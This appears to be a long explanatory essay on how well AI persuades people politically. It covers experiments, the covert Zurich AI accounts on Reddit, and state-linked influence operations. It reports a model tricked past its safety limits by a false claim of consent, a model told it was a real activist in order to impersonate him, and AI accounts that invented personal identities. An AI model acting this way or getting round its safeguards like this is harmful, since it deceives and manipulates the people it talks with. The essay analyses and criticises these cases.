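In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part and were paid. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuading people who are already listening is the easy part. He says getting people's attention is harder, and changing a view they have already formed is harder still.

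Chen and colleagues put the point about attention in terms of two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. For a whole population, this gives:

average shift = share of people who have the conversation × shift among those who do

The share of people who will talk to a persuasive AI can be very small. When researchers at Yale advertised on Facebook, offering a dollar to anyone who would talk politics with an AI, only 73 of the 8,000 people they reached got as far as two rounds of conversation, according to Huxiu. Even if all 73 had moved by 13.9 points, the average shift across the 8,000 would have been 0.13 points. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections whose chatbots texted voters. Only 1.7% replied, although 10% to 20% of those who did kept the conversation going for an hour or more.

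Hackenburg and colleagues concede that a 14-minute exchange is hard to reproduce without paying for it. The participant also hears only one side during those 14 minutes. In the wind farm thread, by contrast, the electrician's claims about noise appear next to the neighbour's about rent, and residents will hear more from their friends, the local paper and the developer before the council votes. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will continue to follow little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to bring about at scale.

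The best test so far of persuasion in ordinary use supports the sceptics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot was instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. A second group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. A third group used only the ordinary version.

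Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's opinions differ), while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The quiet chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in its group never saw it mentioned. That rarity explains only part of the difference, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, yet their opinions moved no further. The quiet chatbot's passages on basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. People also noticed something, because they rated the quiet chatbot as slightly more biased and were less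 willing to keep using it.

Tadepalli also finds no sign of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This evidence is weak because polls can be wrong for many reasons and because it concerns advertisements rather than conversations with AI.

One reply to the sceptics is that participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments could leave after two rounds but stayed for about seven, so they apparently didn't find the conversations a chore. But people who sign up for paid studies are probably more patient than most. A better reply is Chen and colleagues' estimate that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for a traditional campaign. They based this estimate on models that were no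 more persuasive than advertisements, although they also thought that traditional methods were much easier to expand.

Linch adds that experiments may underestimate what the models can do, because researchers work under practical and ethical limits that a dishonest operator would ignore. But Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world, and places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional.

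A covert bot has less trouble getting attention because it can join a thread where people are already arguing, and none of them has to agree to talk to a machine. But its posts still compete with everyone else's, and people who argue about politics unprompted tend to hold the views that are hardest to change.

Velez and colleagues point out that a small effect can still decide a close vote. Suppose 4,000 people vote in the town's referendum on the wind farm. If 5% of them read the electrician's arguments and 5% of those readers switch from yes to no, he changes ten votes. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so he moves the margin by 20 votes, or half a percentage point.

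## A covert persuader at work in a Reddit forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, and counted how often the accounts changed someone's mind. The people the team tested this on had not agreed to take part in a study.

### How the forum works

A member posts an opinion that they accept may be flawed and invites others to change it. Every direct reply must challenge at least one aspect of the opinion, but replies further down the thread may agree with it. If an argument leads the poster to reconsider, its writer gets a delta, named after the Greek letter mathematicians use for change.

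The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, includes a thread whose author wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects that schools struggle to staff. After some discussion, another member asked why schools shouldn't raise pay for all teachers instead. The author called this a good argument and awarded a delta. Another delta in the thread came with thanks for pointing out factors the author had ignored, a much smaller concession.

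### From a new post to a reply

A model with web search first checked whether each new post could be answered using only knowledge from before 2024, because at least one of the models had no later training data. The software then randomly assigned the posts that passed to one of three conditions, balanced by topic and readability.

In the generic condition, the models that drafted replies received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and the drafting models received these guesses too. In the "community aligned" condition, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas and used that version to write the replies.

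The software generated 16 drafts for each post. A language model chose one through a knockout tournament, comparing two drafts at a time. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours, usually closer to 10 minutes.

According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the profiling model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent, and added that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) describes this as a way around the models' safety restrictions.

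The accounts rarely held a conversation. After the experiment became public, Reddit let the forum's moderators release an archive of the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses this archive, which contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, with a median length of 226 words. The experiment therefore mostly tested single, carefully selected replies, not the long discussions Harari had warned about.

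### What the team found

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The team dropped the posts that were later deleted, which left 478.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on the forum's style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The team also compared the AI with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Its personalised comments succeeded more often than those of 99% of these members and 98% of the "experts" among them, meaning members who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

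Personalisation added 1.2 percentage points, far too little to measure with this many posts. If each condition had about 159 of the 478, the margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.180 × 0.820 / 159 + 0.168 × 0.832 / 159) ≈ 0.083

The true effect could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of more than 9. The team would have needed almost 16,000 posts in each condition to reliably detect a real gain of 1.2 points. Still, the result fits the small average benefit in the much larger British experiments. Here too, the generic models could read the person's own reasons, because they were in the post.

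The model trained on successful comments did worse than the models without that training, by a margin only slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Training on successful conversations had not helped in the British experiments either.

### Testing the comparison with humans

The AI comment had won a tournament against 15 others, while the human figure is an average that includes hasty replies. The comparison is therefore a better guide to what an operator can achieve than to how well a model argues on its first attempt, because any operator can generate 16 drafts and discard 15. The comparison with experts is harder to dismiss, since those members had a long record of winning deltas.

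The team was generous to the humans in one respect. It counted only direct replies to a post but credited each reply with any delta awarded in the discussion beneath it, so a member who succeeded only on the third attempt still counted as successful.

The deleted posts are a more serious problem because they made up 55% of the total. People who found the replies unhelpful may have been more likely to delete their posts, which would inflate the success rate among those that remained. The published rates imply about 70 deltas on the 478 remaining posts, again assuming groups of equal size. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives larger totals for the whole experiment, 137 deltas from 1,783 comments. These numbers allow some rough checks:

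| How to count | Deltas | Out of | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining posts only | about 70 | 478 | 14.6% |
| All posts, if no deleted post produced a delta | about 70 | 1,061 | 6.6% |
| All comments by the AI accounts | 137 | 1,783 | 7.7% |

Even the lowest of these rates is more than twice the human rate. That comparison is probably too harsh on the AI, because leaving out deleted posts may have raised the human rate too. The omission could explain much of the AI's lead, but probably not all of it.

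It is less certain how far the deltas reflect changes in belief. Nobody measured the posters' opinions before and after they read a comment, or a month later, so these rates don't show how much attitudes shifted. Some posters may also have awarded deltas only out of courtesy. And the AI could attack whichever part of an opinion looked weakest, whereas the electrician has to oppose the wind farm every time.

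### Invented lives

Many of the comments relied on invented personal experiences. One account claimed to be a male victim of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. According to The Decoder, an account arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy claimed to have been a surrogate mother.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the archived comments and had people check samples of its work. The account claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a past trauma, in 42.9% of the comments. It appealed to personal experience in 64.7% and referred to outside sources, such as laws or research, in 74.8%, but cited formal credentials in only 3.9%. Earlier studies of the forum had found that most human counterarguments contained no claim to authority, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human ones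 from the same threads.

The comments also combined disagreement with concessions. Some 93.3% disagreed with or corrected the poster, and 72.6% contained some agreement or acknowledgement.

No one knows how much the invented personal histories contributed to the deltas. The archive doesn't show which model or condition produced a comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not re-estimate the success rates, nor does anyone else appear to have done so. The AI's lead may partly reflect its ability to invent whatever testimony suited the post. Human members can lie about themselves too, but they usually have real experiences to draw on.

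Other AI use on the forum may have distorted the results. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) points out that the comparison assumes no other member was using AI to improve their arguments. If some were, the measured success rate for humans was probably too high and the AI's true lead larger. Alpert and Adams raise the possibility that some of the posters were language models. Since models without firm instructions often concede arguments, such posters might have awarded deltas easily and made the AI look more persuasive than it was. There is no evidence that either happened often enough to matter.

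### Who noticed the accounts

The team reported that the forum's users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. But some readers may have been suspicious and kept quiet, because the forum's rules appear to have discouraged such accusations. When the moderators revealed the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they had to reassure members that discussing the fake accounts would not break Rule 3.

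They also had little reason to suspect anything. The researchers said the accounts still active after the first two weeks posted about 10 to 15 times a day, in a forum with about 7,000 daily posts. At that rate, someone who could tell AI comments from human ones 60% of the time would have been wrong in more than 99% of their accusations.

Reddit itself was much better at detecting the accounts. Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* reports that the team started with 34 accounts and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks. A shadow-banned account can still read the forum, but other users can't see its posts. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that a Reddit spokesperson later said the company had identified most of the accounts before the team disclosed the experiment.

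These facts are compatible with the team's report about users. Unlike readers, a platform can see when an account was created, where it connects from and whether it behaves like other accounts. Reddit has not said how it detected the 21 accounts, but it may not have relied on their writing. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that the company had not known about the experiment, so it presumably removed them as inauthentic accounts. The other 13 continued for months, long enough to complete the study.

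### The dispute over consent

The researchers argued that they could not have asked for consent without ruining the experiment. People in paid studies know that someone may be trying to influence them, unlike the targets of a real covert campaign. The team also pointed out that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views, and said that none of its comments had advocated harmful positions. That last claim is hard to accept, since The Decoder's examples include an account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

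The moderators replied that the forum banned undisclosed AI and that they would have refused permission if the team had asked. They objected to the profiling and false identities, and said the team had switched from the "values based arguments" the ethics committee authorised to personalised ones without a new review. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), however, one moderator said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first.

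The moderators also argued that the experiment was unnecessary, because OpenAI had recently studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. This method deceives nobody, but it can't show whether the person who held the opinion would have changed it, so the team had a real reason to want a field experiment. It had a much weaker reason to hide the experiment from the moderators, who, if they had agreed to it, could have kept it secret from other members.

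In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, set out conditions for research without prior consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the answer should be worth the intrusion. Researchers should then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils. She thought posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the experiment was no longer low-risk, but admitted she might not have foreseen it as a reviewer.

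Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, was more concerned about the forum as a whole. She asked whether its members would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots and, if not, whether the forum could still serve its purpose. Asking individuals for consent would not have resolved this, because even people who never encountered one of the AI accounts now have reason to doubt that strangers on the forum are human.

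### Warnings, apologies and an unpublished paper

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The draft nevertheless described the study as approved by the committee. After the moderators complained, the committee said it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It also judged the risks minimal and thought suppressing the paper would be disproportionate, given the value of its findings.

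The university later distanced itself from the experiment, telling Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, partly because it was unclear whether to investigate the university or individuals. The university said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experimenting on them.

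The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment. The moderators asked them not to publish, and they at first refused, according to The Atlantic. The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April, and within days the researchers gave up their plan to publish. They also apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data. By then they had received dozens of death threats, one researcher told a colleague. The team withdrew public access to its draft, but the draft still circulates because Retraction Watch kept a copy.

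Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced "formal legal demands" without saying what they were. The company also increased efforts to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

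## Covert bots in real campaigns and the appearance of a majority

The Zurich team kept records of its accounts and counted their successes. People who run covert bots for governments or paying clients don't publish such figures, so most of the evidence about real campaigns comes from the AI companies and platforms that detect them, and from software that scans public posts for AI-generated text.

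News reports often don't distinguish between ordinary users who ask a chatbot to write or polish a comment, automated accounts that post message after message without answering anyone, and covert bots that hold a conversation to change the other person's mind, as the electrician does. A forum can fill with AI-polished comments without any covert bots, and a campaign can flood a public survey without using a language model.

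### AI text on Reddit

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) estimates how much of Reddit's text comes from AI, using 38 million comments posted in 51 large forums between January 2022 and December 2024. The detector, Fast-DetectGPT, compares how predictable a text is with how predictable altered versions of it would be. Because detectors are unreliable on short texts, the researchers tested only the 9 million comments of at least 250 tokens, or very roughly 190 words. They counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector put the probability at 99% or more.

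By this strict standard, AI text was rare. The highest monthly share was 8.46%, in r/teenagers in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. In the five discussion forums, which included r/politics and r/ChangeMyView, no month exceeded 1.28%. La Cava and colleagues suggest that this is because people who come to argue want to express their own views. The discussion forums' low peak doesn't necessarily mean their average was low, though, since they supplied 16% of the comments tested and, if the published breakdown means what it seems to, 21% of those flagged.

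A strict threshold reduces false alarms but lets more AI text through, and both errors affect the measured share. The true share is:

true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) / (share of AI text caught − false-alarm rate)

Neither error rate is known for these Reddit comments, and the answer depends heavily on both. For the peak of 1.28% in r/politics, some invented error rates give:

| AI text caught | False-alarm rate | True share |
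|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 80% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 1% | 1.5% |

A false-alarm rate of 1.28% would account for every flagged comment in r/politics that month, even if AI wrote none of them. The share of AI text may also be different among the three-quarters of comments that were too short to test. The data end in December 2024, so the share today is probably higher, and text from newer models may be harder to detect.

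Even a perfect count of AI-written posts would reveal little about covert persuasion, because a detector can't tell someone who asked a chatbot to correct their English from an operator promoting a cause. The Zurich accounts wrote only about 0.2% of their forum's daily posts, a share too small to separate from the detector's errors.

### Automated accounts

Most accounts that Reddit users recognise as bots are helpers. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) studied 3,389 of these accounts, taken from two websites that collect the "good bot" and "bad bot" verdicts users post in reply to bots. They sorted them into 18 types, including bots that moderate forums, supply information or make jokes. They mostly left out Reddit's own AutoModerator, which has posted more than 600 million comments since 2015 and would have swamped the rest.

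The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022. This count can't show whether covert bots also declined, because an account made the list only if it received at least ten votes from people who took it for a bot, and a successful covert bot would receive none. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount malicious bots, but argue that moderation and voting make such bots a less severe problem on Reddit.

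### A bot that talked to an activist's friends

Covert bots that hold conversations are much harder to find in the public evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. Only one clearly involved live conversations with people who, as far as the company knows, were unaware that an AI was taking part.

Anthropic linked that operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and its political front. At least four of the operators worked for the front's official media outlets, but the company could not verify how far the leadership controlled them. The operators cloned a real activist's Telegram account, had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, and told it in Persian that it was now that man. Then they used it to talk politics with his contacts.

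The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Separately, they collected data from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history, probably to tailor messages to them. This is the documented case closest to Harari's warning about a bot that gets to know someone. If such a profile leaked, it could harm a person living under the Iranian government far more than a change of opinion would.

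It is unknown whether anyone's opinion changed, because Anthropic can see what operators ask its model to write but not how readers respond. The company also calls the cloned account "AI-assisted", a term that doesn't specify how much humans steered it. And the contacts thought they were talking to someone they knew, so even if it were proven that the account persuaded them, that would not show that a stranger such as the electrician could.

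### Comments made to order

More often, operators use AI to produce posts in bulk. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two such campaigns, both probably from China. One, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", was probably the work of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company whose clients include provincial governments.

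The team asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for short English comments and comic strips about data centres pushing up household electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake posted them on X beside links to genuine news stories. In a related effort aimed at overseas Chinese, the team posed as immigrants, students, mothers and clerks living in the United States. It also had ChatGPT draft messages urging a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI does not describe any conversation that followed.

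The operators of the other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", ordered large batches of short, colloquial comments. One operator described the campaign's accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Most of the posts that OpenAI found from this campaign drew little or no response. The company found no sign that either campaign had spread beyond its own accounts or shifted public opinion.

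OpenAI has a stake in this because it depends on data centres and because accounts connected with "Tech and Tariffs" had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI does concede in its report that the data-centre campaign exploited worries Americans already had. Still, neighbours could now dismiss someone who opposes a local data centre as a Chinese bot, much as Twitter users dismissed political opponents as bots.

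Reports by AI companies also miss operators who run models on their own computers. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a *New York Times* article citing US officials and security researchers, reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel used freely downloadable Chinese models to run hundreds of AI agents. With very little human involvement, the agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent this. The campaigns were crude, but no AI company could cut off the operators' access to the models.

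### The vaping consultation

Bulk posting can work without any persuasive messages if it makes an opinion look common. A British government consultation nearly became an example of this.

In October 2023, the Department of Health and Social Care asked the public about its plans for a "smokefree generation" and for reducing youth vaping. It received 118,756 responses and identified 90,835 of them (76%) as the work of bots, according to the University of Bath's announcement *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). The study, by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, appeared in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026.

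Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the flagged responses answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Including the bots would have made it appear that 81.3% of respondents opposed restrictions, when 79.6% of the remaining respondents were in favour.

The sender used far more responses than necessary. Of the 27,921 remaining responses, about 22,200 supported restrictions. If all the others opposed them, the number of fake responses needed to create a majority against was:

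(0.796 − 0.204) × 27,921 ≈ 16,500

The actual number was more than five times that, and the excess probably made the campaign easier to notice. The department said fraudulent responses were often duplicated many times and arrived rapidly from a small number of internet addresses. It also found answers that did not fit the path a person would take through the form. It left the flagged responses out of its analysis. The restrictions became law.

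There is no evidence that the flagged responses were generated by AI, although press reports called them the work of "AI bots", including Bowthorpe (2026), *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'*. The responses contained only ticked boxes and no written answers, so a simple script could have produced them decades ago. The study does not identify the technology used. Maani and Gilmore think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and note that it is consistent with the tobacco industry's past efforts to influence consultations, but they could not establish who was responsible. They also could not check the department's classification, because the department withheld the technical data.

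The case is evidence of a failed attempt to fake a majority, but not of a machine persuading anybody. In a future attempt, a language model could answer the open questions in thousands of different ways. That would remove one of the signs the department relied on, though not the shared internet addresses.

### A few accounts in a quiet thread

A forum can be easier to distort than a consultation, because most people read without writing. Suppose 1,000 residents read the wind farm thread, of whom 600 support the turbines and 400 oppose them. If 2% of each group post one comment, there are 12 comments in favour and 8 against. An operator then adds four accounts that post five comments each:

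| Situation | Comments for | Comments against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bots | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| Four bots, five comments each | 12 | 28 | 70% |
| Half the supporters then fall silent | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Four bots, but 20% of residents comment | 120 | 100 | 45% |

Four accounts among more than a thousand readers make a minority look like a 70% majority. A reader who counted names instead of comments would find 12 on each side, which still overstates the minority's share. The method depends on most residents staying silent. As the last row shows, if one in five wrote something, the same 20 comments would not be enough to create an apparent majority.

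The third row illustrates what the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called the spiral of silence. People who think they are outnumbered speak up less, which makes their side look even smaller. In a computer simulation by Björn Ross and colleagues (2019), bots making up 2% to 4% of a highly polarised network could tip the apparent climate of opinion in two cases out of three. Ross and colleagues built in the assumption that people fall silent when they feel outnumbered, so the simulation is not evidence of how often people do.

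Numbers can also persuade people who aren't afraid to speak. If a resident has no idea whether turbines are noisy, it is reasonable to learn from what the neighbours report. Suppose she starts at even odds and thinks each neighbour is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. After n neighbours have called the turbines noisy, the odds that they are right should be:

(0.6 / 0.4)ⁿ to 1

Five such comments give odds of 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%. The resident's reasoning is valid, but it assumes that five people wrote the comments independently. If one operator wrote all five, they count as one opinion at most. If the operator had chosen the message beforehand, they are no evidence at all.

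### Experiments with groups

Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments in which people had to say which of three lines matched another in length. They nearly always got it right when alone. When everyone else in the room, all working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer, people went along with it in 36.8% of their judgements. Having more than three people give the wrong answer made little difference. But when one other person in the room gave the right answer, people erred only about a quarter as often.

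This strengthens the case for replying to a bot for the sake of onlookers, because one visible objection may make other residents more willing to disagree. The comparison is limited because Asch's participants sat in a room with the majority and had to answer aloud. Some also knew their answer was wrong when they gave it, so a group can change what people say without changing what they think.

A group of machines seems to influence people less when they know they are dealing with machines, though this may not hold for language models. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues repeated Asch's experiment with three small humanoid robots. Children often copied the robots' wrong answers, but adults did not. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Tianqi Song and colleagues had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several. People felt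 more pressure and moved further towards the agents' position when several agents presented it, even though the content was the same.

That result matters for covert bots because it suggests that splitting one case among several speakers makes it more persuasive. The participants knew the agents were artificial. People who believed they were fellow residents would presumably feel at least as much pressure, but Song and colleagues did not test that.

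Votes can create a similar impression with even less effort. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) randomly gave new comments on a news site one fake upvote or downvote. The upvote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average, while other users largely corrected the downvote. A bot network could give each of its own comments that first upvote, making them more visible.

### The argument about swarms

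Daniel Schroeder and colleagues combined these concerns in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, and adjust to people's responses with little human supervision. Older campaigns were expensive because they needed many workers, or easy to spot because they repeated the same text. A swarm would avoid both problems. Their main fear is that a swarm could enter a community, learn how its members talk and make it look as if many independent people agree.

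Operators have already used most of these parts. The agent that impersonated the Iranian activist ran on a shared platform with long-term memory. The agents in the *New York Times* report opened and ran accounts with almost no human help. In Kenya, Anthropic found an operator who had Claude write batches of exactly 50 X posts that were meant to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. An Istanbul company sold a system for use in Malaysian politics that managed about a thousand fake X accounts and had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account.

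None of these operations both combined all the parts and demonstrably changed what a community believed. They also left traces that better writing would not have hidden. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake local news sites, backed by more than 250 commenting accounts. The agency had registered the sites within a ten-week period, the accounts dated from the same period, and the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Such traces are a reason to look for coordination between accounts instead of judging each comment on its style, and Schroeder and colleagues recommend the same approach. But they may also be why these operators were caught, and a swarm that spread out its registrations and posts might go unreported.

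### How few people the campaigns reach

Both Anthropic and OpenAI rate campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider spread. "Tech and Tariffs" and the Kenyan campaign were in Category One. The French network, the Malaysian system and the impersonation of the Iranian activist were in Category Two, with no evidence that any of them had reached a wider public. The French network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response.

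The widest genuine reach came from conventional media. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts that a radio station broadcast every day, which put the operation in Category Four. Claude saved labour, but the scripts reached people through the station's own audience.

Earlier research on human trolls supports the same conclusion. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from American Twitter users with the posts they could have seen from Russia's Internet Research Agency before the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of it fell on strongly identified Republicans, who needed little persuading. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

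DiResta (2026) reviews how AI is changing influence operations in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* and concludes that it can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that questions remain about whether they influence public opinion. That conclusion seems right, because the evidence is weak both for and against such an effect. Engagement may have been low partly because the AI companies stopped some operations before they could build an audience, and a lack of likes and replies does not prove that silent readers were unaffected.

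Some operators may be trying to change what people talk about rather than their opinions. Researchers at Clemson University followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, spread by the Russian campaign Storm-1516, through social media and into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that changing what people talk about is now the main aim of such campaigns. A survey of attitudes could miss that kind of success entirely.

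The Breakout Scale can understate a campaign's influence on local politics. It measures how far a message travels, so a campaign confined to a single town forum would stay in Category One even if every voter in the town had read it. The electrician's operator doesn't need to reach a wider public. If that thread is the council's only measure of local opinion, the operator needs only enough accounts to make 400 opponents appear to outnumber 600 supporters.

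## What changes when people are told

If each of the electrician's posts were labelled as written by an AI, the neighbour would know she was arguing with an AI, but she might find the arguments just as persuasive. Researchers have tested telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (identity disclosure) and telling them what the system has been instructed to persuade them of, and how (intent disclosure).

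### One chatbot with three notices

For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each talk with GPT-5.6 Terra in July 2026 about one of 60 policies. They always instructed the model to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that this was its goal. They told all participants that a campaign promoting the policy was contacting them.

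One group saw no notice. A second group had to view a card for at least ten seconds that said their partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person", and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The card and banner imitated the notice that EU law has required since August 2026. For the third group, the card also warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, stated the position it would argue for, and included the text of those instructions, including the order to hide its goal.

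Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, by 13.1 with the identity disclosure and by 6.3 when the card also disclosed the intent. These are raw changes because every group talked to the persuasive chatbot, but random assignment makes the differences between the groups meaningful.

Two averages as close as 12.6 and 13.1 don't prove that the label did nothing, because a study can be too small to find a real difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting any data, they set a limit of 3.7 points in either direction and planned to call the two conditions equivalent only if the results could rule out an effect that large. Their model put the label's effect at 0.06 points, and the margin of error they report implies a standard error of about 1.23. The distance from the estimate to the nearer limit, in standard errors, is:

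(3.7 − 0.06) / 1.23 ≈ 3.0

If the label really changed the shift by 3.7 points, an estimate this close to zero would occur in about two of every thousand such studies. An effect of a point or two is still possible.

The intent disclosure roughly halved the change, to 6.3 points, and was estimated to reduce it on all 60 policies. That is still a large change, given that people had just read the chatbot's instructions. People who saw the disclosure did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than those without a notice. They reported thinking of more counterarguments and found the chatbot more manipulative, though they were not noticeably angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties against it, which gives operators a good reason to avoid such a notice.

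### What puts people on guard

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card disclosed several things, so their experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, suggest that a general warning may be enough. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read beforehand that language models can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. These warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the model would take made no significant difference.

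The 48% figure depends on how the results are pooled. When Orchinik and Rand pooled them in points instead of percentages, the reduction was about 2 points, roughly a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the average change is itself very uncertain.

Telling people which side a model favours seems to matter more when that side is a political party. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 tried to correct an economic misconception that each of 2,144 American participants held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the model's training data favoured the opposing party's sources. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician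 from that party, and it cut persuasion by 28% (plausible range 16% to 40%). Participants who saw it also wrote and argued more. A warning of bias that named no party had a smaller effect. The partisan warnings reduced persuasion among both Democrats and Republicans, though each group was told that the same model favoured the other party.

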